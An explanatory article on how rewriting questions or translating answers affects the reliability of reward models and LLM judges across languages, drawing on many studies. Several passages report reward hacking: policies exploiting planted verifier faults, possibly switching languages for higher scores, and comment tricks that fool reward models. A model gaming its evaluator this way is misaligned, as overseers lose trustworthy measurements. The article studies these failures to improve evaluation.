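# Rewriting the question or translating the answer to keep an AI evaluator within its competence

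## Evaluators that are reliable in only some languages, formats and fields

An AI evaluator is anything that scores, ranks or accepts an AI model's answers, such as a second model, a checking program or a person. Developers use evaluators to measure how good a model is and to train it. Most evaluators judge some material well and the rest badly. When an evaluator can't judge an answer well, a developer can either look for another evaluator or keep the current one and rewrite the question or transform the answer to suit it.

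Take a Spanish speaker who asks a chatbot why her mayonnaise keeps splitting. The chatbot writes two answers in Spanish. One explains that the oil went in too fast and tells her to whisk the broken sauce slowly into a fresh yolk. The other, just as fluent, tells her to pour in more oil. To decide which answer to reinforce, the developer has a reward model, a model that gives an answer a numerical score, and its training data consist of people's preferences between English answers to English questions. There are four ways to use it:

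- Score the Spanish answers against the Spanish question, and hope that what the reward model learned in English carries over.
- Put the question in English and leave the answers in Spanish (query rewriting).
- Translate both answers into English and score them against the English question (output transformation).
- Ask the chatbot in English in the first place and score the English answers it writes (task rewriting). The reward model is then on home ground, but nobody has scored the Spanish answers that the user would have read.

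*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first three treatments on Spanish answers, using a score derived from a model trained on English preferences. The score agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts between 46% and 61% of the time, depending on the treatment, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### What evaluators take in and give out

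The policy is the model being evaluated or trained, which here is the chatbot. A reward model takes a question and one of the policy's answers and outputs a single number with no explanation.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate answers. The prompt usually contains a role, a rubric and an output format, followed by the question and one or more answers. The model returns a grade, a label such as "correct", or a preference between two answers, often with a sentence of justification.

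A verifier accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed criterion. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) write a verifier as a function V(x, y) of a question x and an answer y, with a value of 1 or 0. Many verifiers need a third input, such as an answer key to compare a final maths answer with or a set of tests to run a program against. Some verifiers are language models that decide whether an answer matches the key.

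A human expert considers the question and the answers, using whatever tools and time the job allows, and gives a preference, a grade or a written objection. Experts are slow and expensive, and they too are competent in only some areas. For example, a good judge of Spanish recipes may not read Telugu. Experts also supply most of the trusted labels that developers use to test the other evaluators.

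### From two scores to a preference

Reward models learn from pairs. For a question x, somebody preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores r into the probability of that preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_w)} + e^{r(x,\,y_l)}}$$

If the good mayonnaise answer scores 2 and the bad one scores 1, the probability that the good one is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the scores were 3 apart, it would be 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

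The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a given question therefore doesn't change the result. If both answers in every training pair are in the same language, training doesn't require the scores for Hindi and English to be on the same scale. The standard test of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the evaluator prefers the same answer as a trusted label, with chance at 50%. It also depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't detect a constant added to both scores.

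*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four LLM judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The evaluators often ranked more than 90% of answer pairs correctly. But with one cut-off score for all languages, the share of answers that the reward models accepted differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages. The overly generous scores went mostly to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. An evaluator can therefore be reliable enough to rank two Ukrainian answers but not to decide whether either is good enough to publish.

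### Why errors cost more in training than in measurement

If the aim is to measure a model, a faulty evaluator is still useful provided somebody knows how faulty it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that dates from 1978. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and p the share of all answers that it accepts. The estimate of the model's true accuracy is

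$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7), a model whose answers it accepts 60% of the time is right about 50% of the time. A modest set of answers with human labels is enough to estimate q₁ and q₀.

The correction needs more care when the judge's error rates differ between the two systems being compared, as they might if one answers in English and the other in Spanish. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a judge that accepts 90% of the good answers from an old system but only 87% of those from a new one. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Human labels for both systems would reveal the problem without changing the answers.

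During training, the policy writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. If the evaluator mistakenly gives high scores to a kind of answer that the policy can reliably produce, the policy is likely to produce it more often.

Egashira and colleagues showed this by planting faults in a perfect verifier for simple arithmetic problems. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean verifier. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The initial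 error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome, since even a very low rate of false acceptances could lead to total collapse.

Other errors do much less harm. When the planted fault was to reject correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid that format, and training was slower but reached about the same result. Training is also fairly robust to random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions left one model at 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% without the flips, although a different model collapsed at 30%. The worst way for a developer to handle Spanish answers is therefore one that leads the evaluator to reward some recognizable kind of bad answer, even if the evaluator's average accuracy is respectable.

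The effect of an evaluator's errors also depends on where they fall on the quality scale. In the theoretical analysis of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still trains a policy almost as well as a perfect reward model would, once training has moved the policy some way from its starting point. A reward model that ranks the best answers in reverse order looks acceptable early in training but fails later. Training pushes the policy towards the top of the scale, while pairwise accuracy over a general sample of answers includes many pairs from further down.

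Zhou and colleagues found that score scales shift between languages. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant bonus for every answer is harmless because the ranking stays the same. But a bonus for one language is harmless only while the policy cannot choose its language. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that a policy could collect higher rewards just by switching languages.

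### The competent domain

The competent domain of an evaluator is the set of question-answer pairs on which its verdicts are reliable. It is defined over pairs because how hard an answer is to check depends on the question. The answer "0.5" is easy to check if the question is "What is half of one?" and very hard to check if the question is "What share of these patients would have recovered without treatment?" The Spanish mayonnaise answer forms one pair with the Spanish question and another with an English question that asks for a reply in Spanish, and a reward model may judge the second pair more reliably. Query rewriting can therefore help even though it leaves the answer unchanged.

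Language is one limit on where an evaluator is reliable. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a reward model called Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored a poor answer to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A single threshold for both languages rejected only the English version.

An evaluator may also be reliable only for answers in certain formats. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings may reject one if the answer key has the other. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently.

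The reliability of rule-based checkers also varies by field. Gupta and Joshi found that these checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but 35% to 58% in general science. On the mathematics questions, the answers they accept are almost always correct, so their main fault there is rejecting correct answers.

Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a policy's answers drift away from any such collection during training. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

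### How large the language problem is

The figure most often quoted comes from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They took five datasets with parallel content, covering 25 languages in all and ranging from reading comprehension to maths problems and summaries, and asked five LLM judges whether each answer was correct. A consistent judge should reach the same verdict on the same answer in every language. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

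$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here P̄ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters, and P̄ₑ is the rate expected if the raters assigned "correct" and "incorrect" at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu give an average of about 0.3, but in their main results the 25 values for yes/no verdicts average 0.24, and those for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17.

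The low kappa values make the disagreement between languages look larger than it is. Every answer in the experiment was a reference answer, so the judge should have accepted them all, and a judge that accepts nearly every answer agrees with itself by chance most of the time. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the reading-comprehension answers and got a kappa of 0.14, which works out to about 96% actual agreement between languages. GPT-4o had the best kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but the same calculation gives only 79% agreement. A low kappa in this design shows that the judge wrongly rejects different answers in different languages, which can happen even when most of its verdicts stay the same across languages.

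On the maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed about as often as chance would predict (a two-rater kappa of 0.002). Aya-Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, accepted only 56% of the correct maths answers, which Fu and Liu suspect reflects its limits in maths as much as in language. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

Newer judges are more accurate, at least the expensive ones. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, made about half the answers wrong, which is a fairer test, and found GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet right in 82% to 95% of cases on two reasoning benchmarks. They also report kappas of 0.18 to 0.44, which are hard to reconcile with those accuracies. If the answers were the same in every language, a judge that is right 95% of the time would have a far higher kappa, so the accuracies are safer to rely on. In *Lost in Translation*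 (2026), a test of judges that evaluate answers about images, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap model of the kind developers like to use for bulk scoring, averaged 40.8% over 25 languages.

So the size of the problem depends heavily on the judge and the language, and a developer has to check the combination in use. Researchers often skip that check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A keyword search found 650 papers on LLM judging. Of these, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those 49 actually used a language model to evaluate outputs. In 23 of the 33, the researchers compared the judge with human verdicts or benchmark labels in at least one language. In two others, including Fu and Liu's study, they tested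 only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and the remaining eight had no direct check.

A check in "at least one language" may not cover the language being judged. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a ready-made benchmark existed. Another used GPT-4 to grade Arabic answers, relying on its record in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on low-resource languages. One covered Nepali, one Yorùbá, and one a set of 18 languages that included Telugu and Swahili. In the third, the researchers took the judge's own preferences as the correct labels.

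## Where each fix introduces error

A developer whose evaluator is weak in Spanish can change the question it receives, the answer it receives, or both, and each change introduces its own errors. Here x is the question, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the score. G rewrites the question, and T transforms the answer. For the mayonnaise question, G and T could be the same Spanish-to-English machine translator.

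| Option | What the evaluator scores | What stays outside its competent domain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both texts alone | r(x, y) | The question and the answer |
| Query rewriting | r(G(x), y) | The answer |
| Output transformation | r(x′, T(y)) | Nothing, if the translation is good |
| Task rewriting | r(G(x), z), where z is the policy's answer to G(x) | Nothing, but the answer y that the user would read goes unscored |

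In output transformation, x′ is a version of the question in the evaluator's domain. It is usually G(x), so a developer who translates the answers introduces errors from both G and T. Some experiments avoid G's errors by starting from English questions and keeping the originals to use as x′.

Query rewriting pairs an English question with a Spanish answer, and few preference datasets contain such mixed pairs. A developer has to measure whether a reward model handles them better than all-Spanish pairs.

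Task rewriting gives the evaluator its easiest job, but every error G makes changes the question the policy receives. If G drops half the question, the policy answers only the other half, and the evaluator correctly rewards good answers to the wrong question. Even if G is perfect, the developer has to assume that training the policy to answer better in English also improves its answers in Spanish.

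### Why an error in the question can cancel

Any score can be split into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + s(y) + m(x,y)$$

Here a depends only on the question, s only on the answer (a bonus for length, say), and m on how well the two fit together. When the evaluator compares two answers to the same question, the difference between their scores is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big] + \big[m(x,y_1) - m(x,y_2)\big]$$

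and a(x) has dropped out. Query rewriting runs G once per question and pairs the same G(x) with every answer. If a clumsy translation of the question lowers all the scores by 5, the ranking stays the same.

A reward model trained on English may mark down a Spanish reply to an English question because the reply seems to ignore the user's language. If both mayonnaise answers lose the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

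Some training algorithms also use only comparisons. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. The subtraction removes any shift the scores share, and the division removes any shared stretching of the scale.

T runs separately on each answer. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors that translation adds to the two scores, and Δ is the gap that a perfect translation would give, then

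$$r(x',T(y_1)) - r(x',T(y_2)) = \Delta + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Translation errors in two answers cancel only if they are equal, and there is no reason to expect them to be. Suppose a good Spanish answer about mayonnaise tells the cook to whisk the sauce into a fresh yolk, while a bad one tells her just to add oil. The Spanish word for "yolk", "yema", also means "bud", and a translator that writes "bud" damages only the good answer.

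### Where the cancellation stops

Suppose the Spanish question ends with "and I have no eggs left". The advice about a fresh yolk is then useless, and an answer that suggests whisking the sauce into a spoonful of warm water is better. If G leaves out that last clause, the reward model may well rank the yolk answer higher. This error is in m, because it helps one answer and hurts the other. If G tends to drop such clauses, the error is also systematic and will recur across questions that contain them.

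Real changes to a question tend to affect both a and m. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of questions that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A Skywork reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the question mentioned a white or male person, and the bonus was larger for answers that the policy had written in response to that version of the question. The part of the bonus that all answers share cancels, but the extra part remains, and Demir and colleagues point out that GRPO does not remove such preferences. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for another, the policy learns to answer the two groups differently.

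Harsher edits to the question can wreck the ranking altogether. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and measured how often ten reward models still ranked the better answer first. Several of the edits touched only the question, including these two:

- They encoded it in Rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and added an explanation of the cipher. Skywork's 8B reward model fell from 91% to 66%. Most of the others ended between 60% and 86%, but one dropped to 28%, well below chance.
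- They pasted the better answer above the question with an instruction to ignore it. One model fell from 87% to 44%, although others lost only a few points.

A sensible G would do neither of these things. But if errors in the question affected only a(x), accuracy would not have changed.

When a developer keeps every answer above a cut-off, or the top 30% of answers across all questions, a(x) does not cancel, because the scores being compared belong to different questions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 378 questions with four human-rated answers each. It subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same question from every score. This left the ranking within each question unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the answers in the top 30%. The average helpfulness of the top 30% fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33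 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Picking answers at random gave an average of 2.83 and the original scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, so the largest loss removed at least two thirds of the benefit of using a reward model.

They made that change on purpose. If G translates some questions well and others badly, it could accidentally shift the scores in a similar way, and a test of pairwise accuracy would not reveal the shift.

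### How much noise a translation can add

The following example uses invented numbers. Two answers differ in true quality by 1. The evaluator's score for each is its true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores then has noise of √2σ, and the evaluator ranks the pair correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_J^2 + \sigma_T^2$$

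where d is the gap in quality that reaches the evaluator, σ_J is the evaluator's own noise, σ_T is the noise from translation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose the evaluator's own noise is 1.5 on Spanish answers and 0.8 on English ones.

| Treatment of the answers | Gap d | Evaluator's noise | Translation noise | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
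| Untouched | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 68% |
| Good translator | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Poor translator | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 63% |
| Translator that also repairs mistakes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 61% |

Translation breaks even when it adds noise of √(1.5² − 0.8²), or about 1.27. It can therefore add considerably more noise than the evaluator has in English and still be worthwhile.

A translator that repairs mistakes does more damage, because it makes the bad answer look better than it is. If it halves the gap between the good and bad answers, accuracy is only 67% even when it adds no noise, which is slightly worse than leaving the answers in Spanish.

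Accuracy with the poor translator improves if it makes some of the same mistakes in both answers. If half the variance of its noise is shared between them, accuracy rises from 63% to 67%, still slightly below the accuracy on the original answers.

Suppose that putting only the question into English reduces the evaluator's noise from 1.5 to 1.3. Accuracy is then 71%, the same as with the good translator. If this change also adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 2.0, accuracy is still 71%. But if the evaluator has to accept or reject each answer, with a cut-off midway between the two true qualities, the shared error reduces the proportion of correct verdicts from 65% to 58%.

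So the cancellation argument doesn't settle which fix is better. Query rewriting introduces less harmful errors, but output transformation may remove more of the original problem. If the answers cause most of the evaluator's difficulty, a noisy output transformation can work better than perfect query rewriting.

### Evidence that unfamiliar answers do more harm

There is evidence that the trouble does come mostly from the answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, and a set of English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. The text to be summarized served as the question and the summaries as the answers. They machine-translated one side or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged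 the results:

| Question | Answers | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Foreign | English | 70.3% |
| English | Foreign | 65.7% |
| Foreign | Foreign | 64.4% |

Starting from the bottom row, putting the question into English gains about 1.3 points and putting the answers into English gains about 5.9. Doing both gains 7.9. The pattern was the same in all three languages. (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the 65.7% to replacing words at random, but it comes from the translation test.)

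In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues corrupted words at random, and the reward model was again less sensitive to corruption in the question than in the answer. Even completely random questions lowered its accuracy less than the researchers had expected.

In the noise model above, these accuracies mean that output transformation beats a perfect G as long as translation adds no more noise than about 1.07 times what the reward model already has in English. That is quite a generous allowance, but two features of the design make translating the answers look better than it would be in use:

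- The English answers were the originals, so the gain of 5.9 points is what a flawless T would achieve.
- The foreign answers came out of a machine translator. Some of the drop from 72.3% to 65.7% may be damage done by that translator, which answers written in Spanish by the policy would not have.

Both objections apply to the questions too, but there was a much smaller difference to explain there. The experiment also covers only one reward model from 2023, one task and three well-resourced European languages. It is a reason to take output transformation seriously, but weak evidence about how a current reward model would handle Telugu.

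*reWordBench* suggests how much error a real T might introduce. Wu and colleagues translated English questions and answers into Spanish and back five times, and most of the reward models lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy. This overstates the damage from lost meaning, because five round trips through an older translator are much rougher than one pass through a good one. But when they had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the questions and answers instead, accuracy still fell by 8 to 16 points for most of the models. New wording apparently makes reward models less accurate even when the meaning survives. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models have overfitted to the standard benchmarks, in which case the original scores were inflated and part of the drop reflects that.

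Most of that sensitivity seems to be to the wording of the answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paraphrased only the questions, the rewording accounted for 3% and 5% of the variation in scores from two of the same reward models. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased both the questions and the answers, those two models lost 11 and 16 points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the studies used different data and measures, but it fits the idea that rewording an answer introduces more error than rewording a question. Translated answers may therefore fall partly outside the competence of a reward model that learned from text written directly in English.

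Developers can train the evaluator to be less fragile. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, which reduced its average drop on transformed chat examples from 15.3 points to 7.9. Paraphrasing the questions during training worked less well in their early experiments.

### Reward models that ignore the question

LeVine and colleagues' reward model may have gained little from an English question because it made little use of the question in any language. If m is close to zero, the comparison between two answers reduces to s(y₁) − s(y₂), and G makes no difference.

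Some reward models of that period were close to this extreme. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called Contrast Instructions, built from pairs of similar questions with different answers. In one pair, the first question asks what "RAM" stands for in computing and the second asks what "ROM" stands for. A reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" as an answer to the RAM question, and should score "Random Access Memory" higher when it is paired with the RAM question than with the ROM question.

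Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right question 49.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Three of the researchers scored about 82% on both tasks, though they judged only 100 examples. Ordinary preference training explains part of the failure, since both answers in a training pair respond to the same question. A reward model can often predict which answer people preferred from fluency or length, without learning to match answers to questions.

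Reward models can still fail to notice when an answer drifts off topic. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took good answers to questions and had each rewritten in two longer versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly away from it. A conventionally trained 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time. Lu and colleagues then added a training signal based on how well a separate model could reconstruct the question from the answer, and the figure rose to 64.2%. Both figures are for helpfulness questions only. There seem to have been about 100 of these, so either figure could be off by nearly 10 points.

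Other recent reward models clearly respond to the question. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired an answer with its own question and with several wrong ones, the reward models they tested scored the right pairing highest 94% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 25% by chance. These results differ greatly from those on Contrast Instructions, but the wrong questions were usually on unrelated topics, whereas RAM and ROM differ by one letter.

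Detecting a wrong question is also easier than using the right one to rank answers. A reward model could subtract 10 points from every answer paired with the wrong question, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Query rewriting can help only if the question affects which answer ranks first.

Zhou and Li (2026) tested this more directly in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four answers in different styles and four versions of the question, each written so that a different answer fits best. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one. Among 24 reward models, the best result was 70.0% on pairs of answers and 49.3% at picking the right answer out of four, where chance is 25%.

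Current reward models therefore make some use of a question's wording but miss many of its finer requirements, which limits both the benefit and the damage from query rewriting. If a reward model's score barely depends on the phrase "for teenagers", a faithful translation of the phrase helps little, and it does little harm if G leaves the phrase out. The benefit of a good G and the harm from a careless one both grow as reward models get better at using such details.

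Zhou and Li also measured how often a reward model ranks the four answers in the same order under three phrasings of the same question. A developer could check G the same way, by having it rewrite each question several times and looking for questions where the ranking changes. This would catch unstable rewrites, but not a clause that G drops every time.

### Who writes the text that gets transformed

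During training, the policy writes everything that T receives, so training can reinforce answers that score well only because of a fault in T. The policy normally has no influence over the questions that G receives, because they come from users or a dataset.

If the translator turns a certain kind of muddled Spanish into clear English, the reward model gives the English a high score, and training makes the muddled Spanish more common. Scores rise while the answers get worse for the reader. If the translator is a language model, an answer might also contain text that it follows as an instruction instead of translating. Such cases may be too rare to affect the average score on a fixed set of answers, but Egashira and colleagues planted faults and found that a very low rate of false acceptances can be enough to make training collapse.

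Query rewriting is less vulnerable to this, but not immune. If G always drops word limits from the question, the policy can learn to write answers that are too long, even though it never influenced G. In a multi-turn conversation, the "question" includes the policy's earlier replies, so G does receive text that the policy wrote.

Query rewriting also passes the policy's answer to the evaluator unchanged, including any tricks it contains. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct programs and "# good" to every line of the incorrect ones, the ten reward models ranked only 10% to 63% of the pairs correctly. A transformation T that stripped comments before scoring would have defeated the trick. Transformations can therefore remove some weaknesses while adding others, and a simple rule that deletes comments gives a policy much less to exploit than a translator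 does.

Nobody appears to have measured how much a policy learns to exploit a translator placed between it and the evaluator. Wu and colleagues made their edits by hand and trained no policy to find them, while Egashira and colleagues introduced faults into the verifier itself. A direct test would train one policy on r(G(x), y) and another on r(x′, T(y)), and have Spanish speakers periodically grade the original Spanish answers during training.

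## Scoring an untranslated answer against an English question

Yang and colleagues ran something close to that test. They trained three copies of one chatbot. The first learned from scores for untranslated answers paired with English questions, the second from scores for answers translated into English, and the third from scores for text left entirely in the original language. GPT-4, rather than native speakers, graded the results, and only after one round of training. The first copy did best in all four languages, and translating the answers left the chatbot worse than before. But the treatments differed in more than which text was in English, so the ranking is more reliable than any one explanation of it.

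### The implicit reward

This experiment uses an implicit reward as its evaluator instead of a separate reward model. The implicit reward is a score computed from a chatbot that has already been trained on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Older methods work in two stages. The developer trains a reward model r(x, y), then adjusts the policy π to earn high rewards without drifting far from a reference model π_ref, usually the chatbot as it stood before preference training:

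$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

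$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so Z(x) is unknown. But it depends only on the question, so like a(x) it cancels in a comparison of two answers:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can then compute the log-ratio for a new answer and use it as a score.

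Suppose the preference-trained model gives the good mayonnaise answer a log-probability of −100 and the reference model gives it −110. With β at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the answer scores 1. A bad answer with log-probabilities of −90 and −93 scores 0.3. The bad answer is more probable under both models, but preference training raised the good answer's probability by more. The good answer therefore scores higher, and its Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred is 67%.

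A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. Query rewriting changes only the question in this calculation. The developer gives both models an English question and computes the log-probability each assigns to the Spanish answer.

Without Z(x), the implicit reward can only rank answers to the same question, which is all that this training method needs.

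### The training loop

Yang and colleagues started from a public version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had been through DPO on English preferences. The same model before DPO served as the reference. They chose it because its training recipe is public, so they could be fairly sure that no preferences in other languages had slipped in. One round of their method goes like this:

1. Take 3,000 English questions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by AI, and put them into Spanish, Russian, German and French with Google Translate.
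2. Have the chatbot write ten answers to each question in each language.
3. Pair each answer with the original English question, add an instruction to answer in the target language, and compute the implicit reward minus a penalty for length.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
5. Train the chatbot on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers.

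The chatbot also answers the English questions, and those answers go through the same steps without the language instruction. In the second round, the improved chatbot writes the answers and replaces the old chatbot in the numerator of the reward. The reference model in the denominator stays the same.

The English question appears only in step 3. In step 5, the chatbot trains on the Spanish question with its two Spanish answers, which is probably the right choice. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) built preference pairs whose two answers could be in different languages. Training worked best when the question was in the same language as the preferred answer, and the alternatives scored up to 4.7 points lower on a set of French tests.

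The design helps the treatments that use English questions, partly because those questions were the originals and so contained no translation errors. Any translation errors were in the questions the chatbot received. If Google Translate dropped a clause, the chatbot answered the shortened question and the evaluator judged the answer against the full one.

The second is that the questions came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the English preferences for the chatbot's DPO training. The evaluator had therefore probably been trained on many of the English questions, and the gain from switching to English could be smaller on questions outside its training data.

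### Why the English question needs a language instruction

If all ten answers are in Spanish, any penalty for not matching the language of an English question largely cancels out when the answers are compared. But if one of the ten is in English, it would avoid that penalty and could score higher because of its language alone.

That happens quite often with some models. *Gained in Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot of similar size, wrote less than 70% of its answer in the language of the question in 2% to 34% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the evaluator sees a plain English question, an English reply gets a bonus for matching it. The reply is then likely to become the preferred answer, and training teaches the chatbot to answer Spanish speakers in English.

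Yang and colleagues put an instruction before each English question telling the chatbot to use only the target language unless the question asks for another. If the instruction names Spanish, an English reply should lose points instead of gaining them. The exception covers requests such as "translate this sentence into German".

They did not run the loop without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. The instruction also complicates the comparison between treatments. The all-Spanish treatment had no explicit instruction, although a Spanish question implies one. The treatment with translated answers had neither an instruction nor any trace of the answer's original language. Part of the apparent benefit of an English question may come from stating the language requirement outright. Adding the same instruction, in Spanish, to the Spanish questions would have separated the two effects.

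### Agreement with GPT-4o

To test the rewards, Yang and colleagues took 100 answer pairs per language and asked GPT-4o which answer was better. GPT-4o read the question and the answers in the original language. This is how often each reward agreed with it:

| What the reward is based on | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question with instruction, untouched answer | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
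| Question and answer both untouched | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| English question, translated answer | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Separate reward model trained on multilingual preferences | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

On English answers, the first three are the same reward and scored 71%, while the separate reward model scored 65%.

With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Averaging over the four languages reduces this to about 5. The averages are 65%, 56%, 47% and 62%, so the reward for translated answers is indistinguishable from guessing, and the English question's lead over the separate reward model could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o could also declare a tie, and the paper gives no rule for counting ties. If ties counted as errors, guessing would score below 50%.

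The choice of pairs matters more. Yang and colleagues drew them from the pairs their own method had built, each made up of the best and worst of ten answers according to the reward with the English question. If they tested the other rewards on the same pairs, as the description suggests, the comparison favours the reward with the English question, because the pairs were selected for a wide gap in that reward's scores.

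A rough calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose two equally good evaluators make independent errors, and both quality and errors are normally distributed. If the first evaluator picks the best and worst of ten answers and judges 65% of those pairs correctly, the second will judge only 56% of them correctly. Those are the averages in the first two rows of the table.

The two implicit rewards come from the same two models and score the same answers, so they probably share some errors. That should raise the second figure above 56%, which suggests that part of the 9-point gap is real. The separate reward model's errors are more likely to be independent. If they are, its score of 62% on pairs that another evaluator chose implies that it is the better judge of the two, even though it scores slightly lower in the table.

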